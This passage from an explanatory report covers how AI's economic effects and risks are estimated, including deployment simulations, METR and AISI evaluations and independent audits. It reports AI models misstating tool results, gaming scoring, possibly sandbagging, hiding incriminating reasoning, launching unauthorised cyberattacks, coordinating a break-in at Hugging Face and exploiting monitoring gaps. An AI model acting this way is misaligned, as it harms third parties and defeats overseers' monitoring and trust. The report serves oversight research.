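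| Firms automate 80% of exposed activity instead of 23% | 2.3% |
| Labour costs fall by 80% instead of 27% | 2.0% |
| Both changes | 6.8% |

Later estimates differed by about as much. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Spread over ten years, Acemoglu's 0.66% is close to the bottom of that range. In 2025 Anthropic worked from usage data instead, having Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations would have taken without AI. The estimated time saving averaged about 80%, from which Anthropic calculated that labour productivity could grow by an extra 1.8 points a year if the whole economy adopted such models over ten years. It later reduced this to roughly one point after allowing for tasks that Claude failed. Labour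 productivity is a different measure from Acemoglu's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gap comes from the assumptions about share and saving.

These are all estimates for AI as a whole. Someone assessing a single release needs to estimate its gain over models already in use. If existing models affect 5% of the economy and save 15% within that share, and the new one would raise these figures to 6% and 16%, the release adds 0.21 percentage points (0.96% minus 0.75%). A small error in either pair of figures could easily change the result by more than that.

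Estimating the effect on jobs also requires an estimate of demand, because the hours of work required equal output divided by output per hour. If AI lets developers produce 30% more per hour and customers want 10% more software, hours fall by 15%. If customers want 40% more, hours rise by 8%. Usage data can help estimate the productivity gain but are little help in predicting how much more customers will buy.

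### From faster tasks to finished output

Software offers the best evidence on whether faster tasks lead to more output, because programmers' tools log nearly everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged.

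The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI tools, and the gain grew until their output had doubled after about nine months of use. A stricter comparison, which removes changes that affected the whole company in a given month, puts the gain at 1.5 times. At most a fifth of the gain came from working more days. The extra pull requests were larger, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces.

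But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat, which is reassuring, although some problems from hasty review may take longer than ten months to appear. He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it.

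A pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined AI usage data with the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

| Measure | Effect of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Coding activity, with autocomplete | +40% |
| Coding activity, with interactive agents as well | +140% |
| Coding activity, with autonomous agents as well | +180% |
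| Projects | +50% |
| Releases | +30% |

The project figures come from MIT Sloan's summary of the study, which also reports that app stores received more releases but downloads and reviews did not rise correspondingly. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) shows a similar pattern, with AI writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raising developers' code contributions by only 3.6%.

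Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one can replace only a little of the other. A standard production formula shows what this implies. If C is the amount of AI-assisted coding and H the amount of human work such as reviewing and deciding what to build, both set to 1 before AI, then with equal weights (an assumption made here for simplicity)

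output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25.

| Coding (C) | Human work (H) | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1 | +24% |
| 5.6 | 1 | +26% |
| Unlimited | 1 | +26% |
| 2.8 | 1.2 | +47% |

The first row corresponds to the 180% rise in coding activity. A new model that doubled coding activity again would add almost nothing to output, so an estimator who extrapolated from coding speed would be far too optimistic. If a new model instead helped people get through 20% more of the other work, it would add almost as much to output as all earlier coding tools combined, and extrapolating from past releases would miss that gain. Estimators can therefore learn little from past data about the effect of a model that removes the bottleneck.

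### Benchmarks of occupational tasks

Some forecasts start from benchmarks of tasks that people do at work. For OpenAI's GDPval, for example, professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and other professionals compare a model's results with a human's without knowing which is which. A score on such a benchmark doesn't show how much work firms will automate, but an estimator might use it that way in the share-times-saving formula. If a model did as well as professionals on 80% of tasks, the estimator might assume that firms will automate 80% of exposed activity, as in the second row of the table based on Acemoglu's figures.

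Benchmark tasks come with instructions and files already prepared, so the score doesn't measure the work of deciding what needs doing. Whoever uses the result must also check it. The firm has to adopt the system and reorganise around it too, which took most of a year even at the enthusiastic company that He et al. studied.

The software results suggest that forecasts based on occupational benchmarks should discount the gains heavily. Releases rose by about a sixth as much as coding activity did (30% against 180%). Forecasters should not treat one sixth as a constant, because it reflects one industry and the tools of one period. Each forecast should give separate figures for tasks done, work finished and products used, so that readers can see where the forecaster expects the gains to shrink.

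### Backtesting

The usual way to test a forecasting method is to backtest it, which means giving it only the information available at some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. An informal backtest is possible for the company with 802 developers. Controlled experiments had found that AI made developers 21% to 56% faster at isolated tasks. A forecast for the company based on those experiments would have been too high for the first month, when the gain was about 12%, and too low for the tenth.

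Estimates of catastrophic harm can't be compared with past cases. Jackson and colleagues point out that insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the disasters that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Even the long records of nuclear reactors and Shuttle flights contain few accidents.

Common crimes provide plenty of outcomes to check forecasts against, but it is hard to tell which crimes AI caused. Suppose an estimator forecast that ransomware damage would rise from $20 million to $49.5 million after a release, but it rose only to $30 million. The estimator may have overrated the AI system, companies may have improved their security, or victims may have hidden their losses.

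The baseline without AI is also disappearing. By April 2026, the company studied by He and colleagues labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Only 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis had never used the tools, and the earliest adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues even before they started. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months, a method that works only while there are such colleagues. Three new Anthropic models also came out during the study, but the logs didn't record which one a developer was using, so the researchers could not separate their effects. Even excellent records from a single company therefore could not show what one release had added, which is what a pre-release estimate tries to predict.

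Backtesting is even harder when the estimators are AI models. A model trained in 2026 may have been trained on reports of events in 2025, so asking it to "forecast" those events partly tests its memory.

One partial substitute is sensitivity analysis, in which the estimator changes each input and measures how much the result changes. In a formula that only multiplies, a 10% change in any factor changes the result by 10%, so the factor with the widest plausible range matters most. For Acemoglu's formula, better evidence on how much exposed work firms will automate would help more than a more precise figure for labour's share of costs. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the figures. These checks show which inputs affect an estimate most, but an estimate that changes little under them can still be wrong.

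Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing single steps of a risk model against randomised trials. If a model assumes that AI raises novice hackers' chance of exploiting a flaw from 10% to 30%, and a trial finds that it rises only to 15%, the model's estimate of expected damage from that kind of attack with AI halves, without anyone having observed a real attack. The estimator should make this comparison before putting the trial's data into the model. Otherwise the model will match the trial's result simply because it was built from the same data.

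### Predicting how often a model will misbehave

Predictions about how often a model will do something unwanted are easier to validate, because a popular chatbot produces millions of answers within days of its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI makes such predictions. The team takes recent conversations with the old model, removes its last answer, and has the unreleased model write a new one. Another AI model, the grader, then counts how many of the new answers show each kind of unwanted behaviour. After the release, the same grader repeats the count on the new model's answers in real conversations.

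The team predicted rates for 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The next table gives eight of them, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
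| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these predictions are impressive, especially the one that the model would misstate tool results three times as often as its predecessor. Others were badly wrong. The actual rate of "calculator hacking", in the last row, was 21 times the predicted rate. Over several releases, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

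A fair baseline is the forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation beat this baseline on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the baseline on 8 of 11. Warnings are most useful for these large changes, but nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much.

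Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions on 6 March, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions, which the table shows, on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore could not have fitted the new predictions to the outcomes, but those predictions came too late to inform the release. The first predictions did no better against the lazy forecast.

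Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which the released model runs. The team repeated the simulation with conversations from after the release to separate this problem from changes in what users asked. It concluded that reproducing the conditions perfectly would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering could remove much of the error.

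The simulation also makes evaluation awareness less of a concern. When judging transcripts, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for each group of conventional tests.

The method has limits that more engineering won't remove. The same grader measures both the predicted and the observed rates, so a deception it can't detect would be missing from both, and the prediction would look accurate. The grader often relies on the model's written reasoning, which may become less revealing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra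 does behave better, but there could also be fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour is harder to detect.

OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a catastrophic failure could be much rarer than that. The conversations also come from users of the old model, who had no reason to ask for things it couldn't do. Williams and colleagues tested the method on successive models in the GPT-5 series and warn against assuming that it would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

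### Repeating the predictions without the developer's data

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether the public WildChat conversations could replace them (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026). They had recent OpenAI models write new answers to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared how often the models misbehaved with the rates in real use. Williams and colleagues report this comparison for three GPT-5 models. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. In 64% of cases, the WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

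Sheahan and Carroll's estimates were surprisingly good given that the WildChat conversations they used were two to three years old, and were precise enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones. They were much less useful for behaviour involving agents and tools, where the errors were about 37 times as large as for other behaviour. About two-thirds of the conversations contained no more than two messages from the user, whereas a coding agent may take hundreds of steps. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made the estimates of how often models concealed their uncertainty about three times worse.

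Anyone who can pay for access could repeat the exercise on released models. Sheahan and Carroll did so for 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 prompts. They used an OpenAI model to judge the answers and acknowledge that it might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it also came from OpenAI, so the result doesn't rule out this bias.

An outside researcher would need the developer to provide the unreleased model to make predictions before release that could be compared with OpenAI's. Only the developer can measure the rates in real conversations, so the researcher would have to trust OpenAI's observed rates when checking those predictions.

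## Independent reports on actual models and the access behind them

Before a closed model is released, its developer controls what outsiders can learn about it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of particular models since March 2023, and developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could download and test without permission. Readers of the reports on those 12 evaluations therefore need to know what METR saw, what it accepted on the developer's word, and who could change the text.

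### METR's report on GPT-5

METR published its report on GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. The main question was whether GPT-5, or a slightly improved successor, could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or by copying itself and surviving outside its developer's control. METR measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on software tasks. It judged both dangers unlikely, and restated that judgment when it assessed a later model. Either danger would presumably require the model to do work lasting much longer than two hours.

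This argument fails if GPT-5 deliberately underperformed. METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning, and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR judge this unlikely and also exposed many cases of cheating. But written reasoning is good evidence only if training hasn't taught the model to disguise it, and METR could not examine the training. OpenAI instead answered an "assurance checklist" of questions, and its answers made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

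The public can't judge those answers. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. The published version omits the checklist's details and wording, according to Sato, who worked on it at METR. It also omits longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report that METR sent OpenAI on 1 August. Sato says the omissions didn't affect METR's conclusions, which may well be true, but readers still have to trust OpenAI's answers and METR's interpretation of them.

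OpenAI has since shared more with METR. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version with safeguards removed, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR still needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

METR's GPT-5 report goes further than most evaluations because calling a danger "unlikely" is a judgement about risk. But METR gave no probability or range, so a decision-maker couldn't compare the result with a limit such as 1% a year.

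### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's next large assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered companies instead of a single release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly they were progressing. METR could test the models itself, but it largely had to accept the companies' descriptions of their own monitoring.

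The assessment concerned "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether agents inside the four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start one despite the safeguards. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to stop it. It expected the robustness agents could achieve to increase substantially in the following months.

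This structure comes close to a risk model because it combines what agents can do, what they tend to do and what would stop them, but it lacks numbers. As published, "plausibly" could mean a 20% chance for each of the three conditions, or a 70% chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.8% in the first case and 34% in the second.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on the GPT-5 arrangement. But each could withdraw before approving the release of its information, and METR had agreed not to disclose withdrawals, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also remove non-public information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says that it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither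 solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though these would have helped anyone deciding how closely to watch each company.

### GPT-6 Astra in the UK's simulations

On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other organisations rely on. According to TNW, AISI tested a pre-release version and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous activity. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

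These are test results, and a risk estimate would need several more figures. Suppose companies give Astra 1,000 real tasks a year that offer a similar opportunity, and the classifiers stop 95% of attacks (both figures are invented). If Astra behaved as it did in the simulations, the expected number of completed attacks would be about 15 a year (1,000 × 0.292 × 0.05). If the classifiers stopped 99.9%, it would be about one every three years. The classifiers were off during the test, so it provides no evidence about how many attacks they would stop. It also can't show how often real work offers such opportunities.

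The comparison between the models is more useful. Under the same conditions, Astra completed such attacks 4.6 times as often as its predecessor, so an estimator should be reluctant to assume that the newer model will behave like the older one. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state which claim a test was designed to check, and it distinguishes comparisons between models from tests of safeguards. AISI's result supports a claim about how the two models compare.

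AISI published the result 25 days after OpenAI's system card for Astra, so the public could not use it before the release. OpenAI may have seen the result earlier. OpenAI revised the card's alignment section on 9 September and now warns there that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### What CAISI tests and publishes

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the government's standards agency. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. By September 2025, CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

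OpenAI describes one of these tests, in which CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. ChatGPT Agent can operate a computer and log in to websites for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the design, and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When it combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, it could take over the session about half the time. This kind of testing directly reduces risk because the developer can repair the flaws, but it doesn't show how many criminals would have found them or what damage they would have done.

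The US government can also influence a release directly. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview because the government asked it to. Such a request shows that officials were concerned, but not how likely or severe they thought the harm would be.

CAISI's general approach to testing is easier to examine. In September 2025 it published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), cites NIST's 800-2 guidance as a statement of good practice in disclosing results. These documents help outsiders judge a test, but they don't explain how CAISI would turn unpublished results into advice about a particular release.

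### What tests of the finished model miss

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside evaluators have tested a checkpoint over a remote connection shortly before release. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for months, and some of the most capable models never reach the public. An estimate of a model's effects after release leaves out any harm it causes before then.

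In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an assessment of the finished model would have come too late. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices, and METR published their report on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

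Testing a single agent could not have revealed this coordination. An estimator who assumed the agents were independent would have made the same mistake as one who assumed Fukushima's reactors were independent.

The investigation also had serious limits. OpenAI first allowed the three researchers two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Charnock and colleagues note that they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Being on site did help them ask how OpenAI had assembled its data and request a fuller set of transcripts. Their account of the incident is probably sound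 in outline, but it rests on records that OpenAI supplied. They did not estimate the chance of another incident.

Monitoring inside a company can fail in ways that no test of the model would reveal. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify agents' activity, so anyone was much less likely to review that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

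Evaluators who see only the final checkpoint miss evidence from training. Suppose an early checkpoint cheats openly, the developer penalises the cheating it detects, and the final checkpoint passes every test. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat only where it isn't monitored. Tests of earlier checkpoints, together with records of what the developer rewarded and penalised, could help evaluators tell which happened.

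Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, wants outsiders to assess training runs. Because models may recognise tests, Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access, meaning access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. AISI has suggested testing at intervals, including when a model still in training overtakes the best existing model on general benchmarks and when a developer gives a released model important new tools.

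### Three designs for deeper access

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take a good deal on trust. At the fourth, they verify a company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The levels in between require increasing access and decreasing trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's GPT-5 report, which relied on answers to a checklist, would presumably fall near the bottom of this scale. If reports carried such a label, readers could see how much to discount a reassuring conclusion, which they now have to work out from footnotes.

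The levels describe what an audit achieves. GovAI's paper, by Charnock and colleagues, deals with the practical arrangements for one type of assessment, in which evaluators work inside the company. They organise these arrangements around seven questions:

1. Which systems and practices do evaluators examine?
2. How do they gather information?
3. How long does the assessment last?
4. When does it take place?
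5. What terms govern it?
6. How do evaluators publish their findings?
7. Who receives serious concerns?

They propose that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that the company give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request. The company could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings just because they are unfavourable, and evaluators would say whether a removal affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to government.

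GovAI also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The pace of progress supports this. If time horizons keep doubling every 4.2 months, the rate AISI calculated, they grow about 1.6-fold between quarterly reports and about sevenfold between annual ones. A yearly assessment would mostly describe models the company had already replaced.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts could allow a company to withdraw before evaluators publish, to reassure developers worried about their reputation. This would weaken the other options in the paper. Unless evaluators could disclose the withdrawal, companies could leave without the public knowing, as in METR's pilot.

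Apollo's design starts from specific claims, and in its work at OpenAI it will assess four about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions: that training did not reward it, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes these claims from the published terms.

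The third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose Apollo initially puts the chance that a model has attempted subversion at 10%, then finds no sign of it in the records. If monitors would have detected 90% of attempts, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would have detected only 30%, it falls to about 7%.

Well-defined claims make an assessment easier to turn into an estimate, because each claim can become a step in a risk model. They also help developers protect their secrets. Apollo Research argues that a third party can review sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which supports a developer's claim without revealing how the developer trains its models. But readers then have to trust the reviewer completely. Claims chosen in advance are also likely to miss unforeseen problems, and finding those is one of GovAI's main reasons for putting evaluators inside the company.

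### The case for narrower assessments, and the security risks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, believes outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it, since a company's own teams know their systems best. It considers outside assessments most valuable when a model is near a dangerous capability threshold, when a safeguard is new, or when testing requires specialised or classified knowledge that the developer lacks.

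A practical argument for this position is that few organisations can do the work, and continuous assessment at every company would take most of their staff away from testing models before release. However, the teams that knew Anthropic's monitoring system best had missed the flaw in it. Capability thresholds are also a poor guide to where such flaws will be, since a monitoring system can have a gap regardless of how capable the monitored model is.

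Giving evaluators access creates security risks. Evaluators who connect remotely need login credentials, which a thief might use to steal a model or remove its safeguards. Working on site reduces this risk, but evaluators then learn more by accident, such as by overhearing conversations, and could take that knowledge to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues propose company laptops, supervised rooms and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a rival. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move directly to a competitor.

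Evaluators also need to keep their unpublished test questions private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call for "mutual privacy", since a developer who sees the questions could train a model on them, even unintentionally, and the next score would then overstate the model's ability. This is harder to prevent when evaluators work on site and have to run their tests on the developer's computers.

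An evaluator's own testing can be unsafe too. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that on 28 July 2026, AI agents in a cyber test at AISI took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. Most of these 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest involved GPT-5.6 Sol, both in configurations that were not commercially available. A developer could reasonably ask an outside evaluator to meet the same containment standards as the developer's own staff, although developers' own record that summer was no better.

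### Embedded assessments by December 2026

By December 2026, evaluators had published something about four assessments based on unusually deep access.

| Company and dates in 2026 | Assessors | Subject | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | One METR researcher, for three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Findings, with redactions |
| OpenAI, July and August | Three researchers from METR and Redwood, with six days on site | The Hugging Face break-in | Report, 26 August |
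| OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | Monitoring of internal agents | Broad summary, 22 October |
| Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October | METR | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Redacted report, 5 November |

In the review of OpenAI's monitoring, the two researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a summary. The evaluators could not independently say in the summary what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this,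 so an estimator can't safely assume that the monitoring now works.

The fourth assessment produced the most precise figures. In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its analysis of how far AI might accelerate AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and framing.

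METR then spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. METR's was higher because it included unreleased models, which a researcher with only public data could not have done.

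Readers can put 1.9 and its stated interval straight into a calculation, which they can't do with "unlikely" or "plausibly". But the figure measures past acceleration, not future harm. METR also cautions that the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this drawback but argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other companies go faster. His reason is serious, but removing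 the evidence makes METR's assessment, which had some of the deepest access, among the hardest to verify.

McCandlish describes that study as separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose work it funds, for that programme, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It has since given six METR researchers office space, company laptops and access roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR can publish without it, but Anthropic may ask it to remove narrowly defined categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture.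 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are close to what GovAI recommended, but they are too new to show how Anthropic will respond to a damaging finding.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Their assignments differ considerably:

- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports on its four claims.
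- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful actions.
- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work resembles consultancy more than outside assessment.

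OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not pre-approved by OpenAI contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides' arguments.

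The restriction on conversations matters because employees can point evaluators to problems that no document mentions. Even when an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo may publish what it learned only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The assessment is due to last four months, so Apollo's full findings are unlikely to appear before the spring of 2027.

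## Who chooses, pays and can overrule the estimator

OpenAI chose the four assessors it signed agreements with in November, and Anthropic decided which evaluators to admit and on what terms. Such choices can affect a report even if the developer never disputes a finding. A developer may pick an estimator known for leniency, pay it in a way that rewards favorable results, deny it further access after an unfavorable one, or remove parts of its report. Independence therefore depends on who selects the estimator, how it is paid, whether the developer can withdraw access as punishment, and who controls publication.

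An estimator can have some of these and lack the rest. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement and approved the final text of the published summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic also decided whether METR could test the model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's State Assembly, says evaluators have told her they must be careful so that companies will let them back in (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). An evaluator with this worry may leave out a criticism without being asked, and readers would see no redaction.

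### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements change what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hire and pay themselves. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

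For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a reformed system for two years. They randomly assigned 473 plants in two industrial regions to either that system or the usual one.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
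| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that auditors expected | Unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges that never audited these plants did the re-checks, usually within two weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the trial, they also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants that were under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the same chimneys and pipes.

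Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the re-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within the limits when only about 56% were, so roughly 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant.

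The reforms reduced this false reporting by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the reformed group than at the others. The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose or paid them, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new scheme.

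Six months after the last audits, emissions at plants in the reformed group were also 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of how badly waste water harms a river, a change of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

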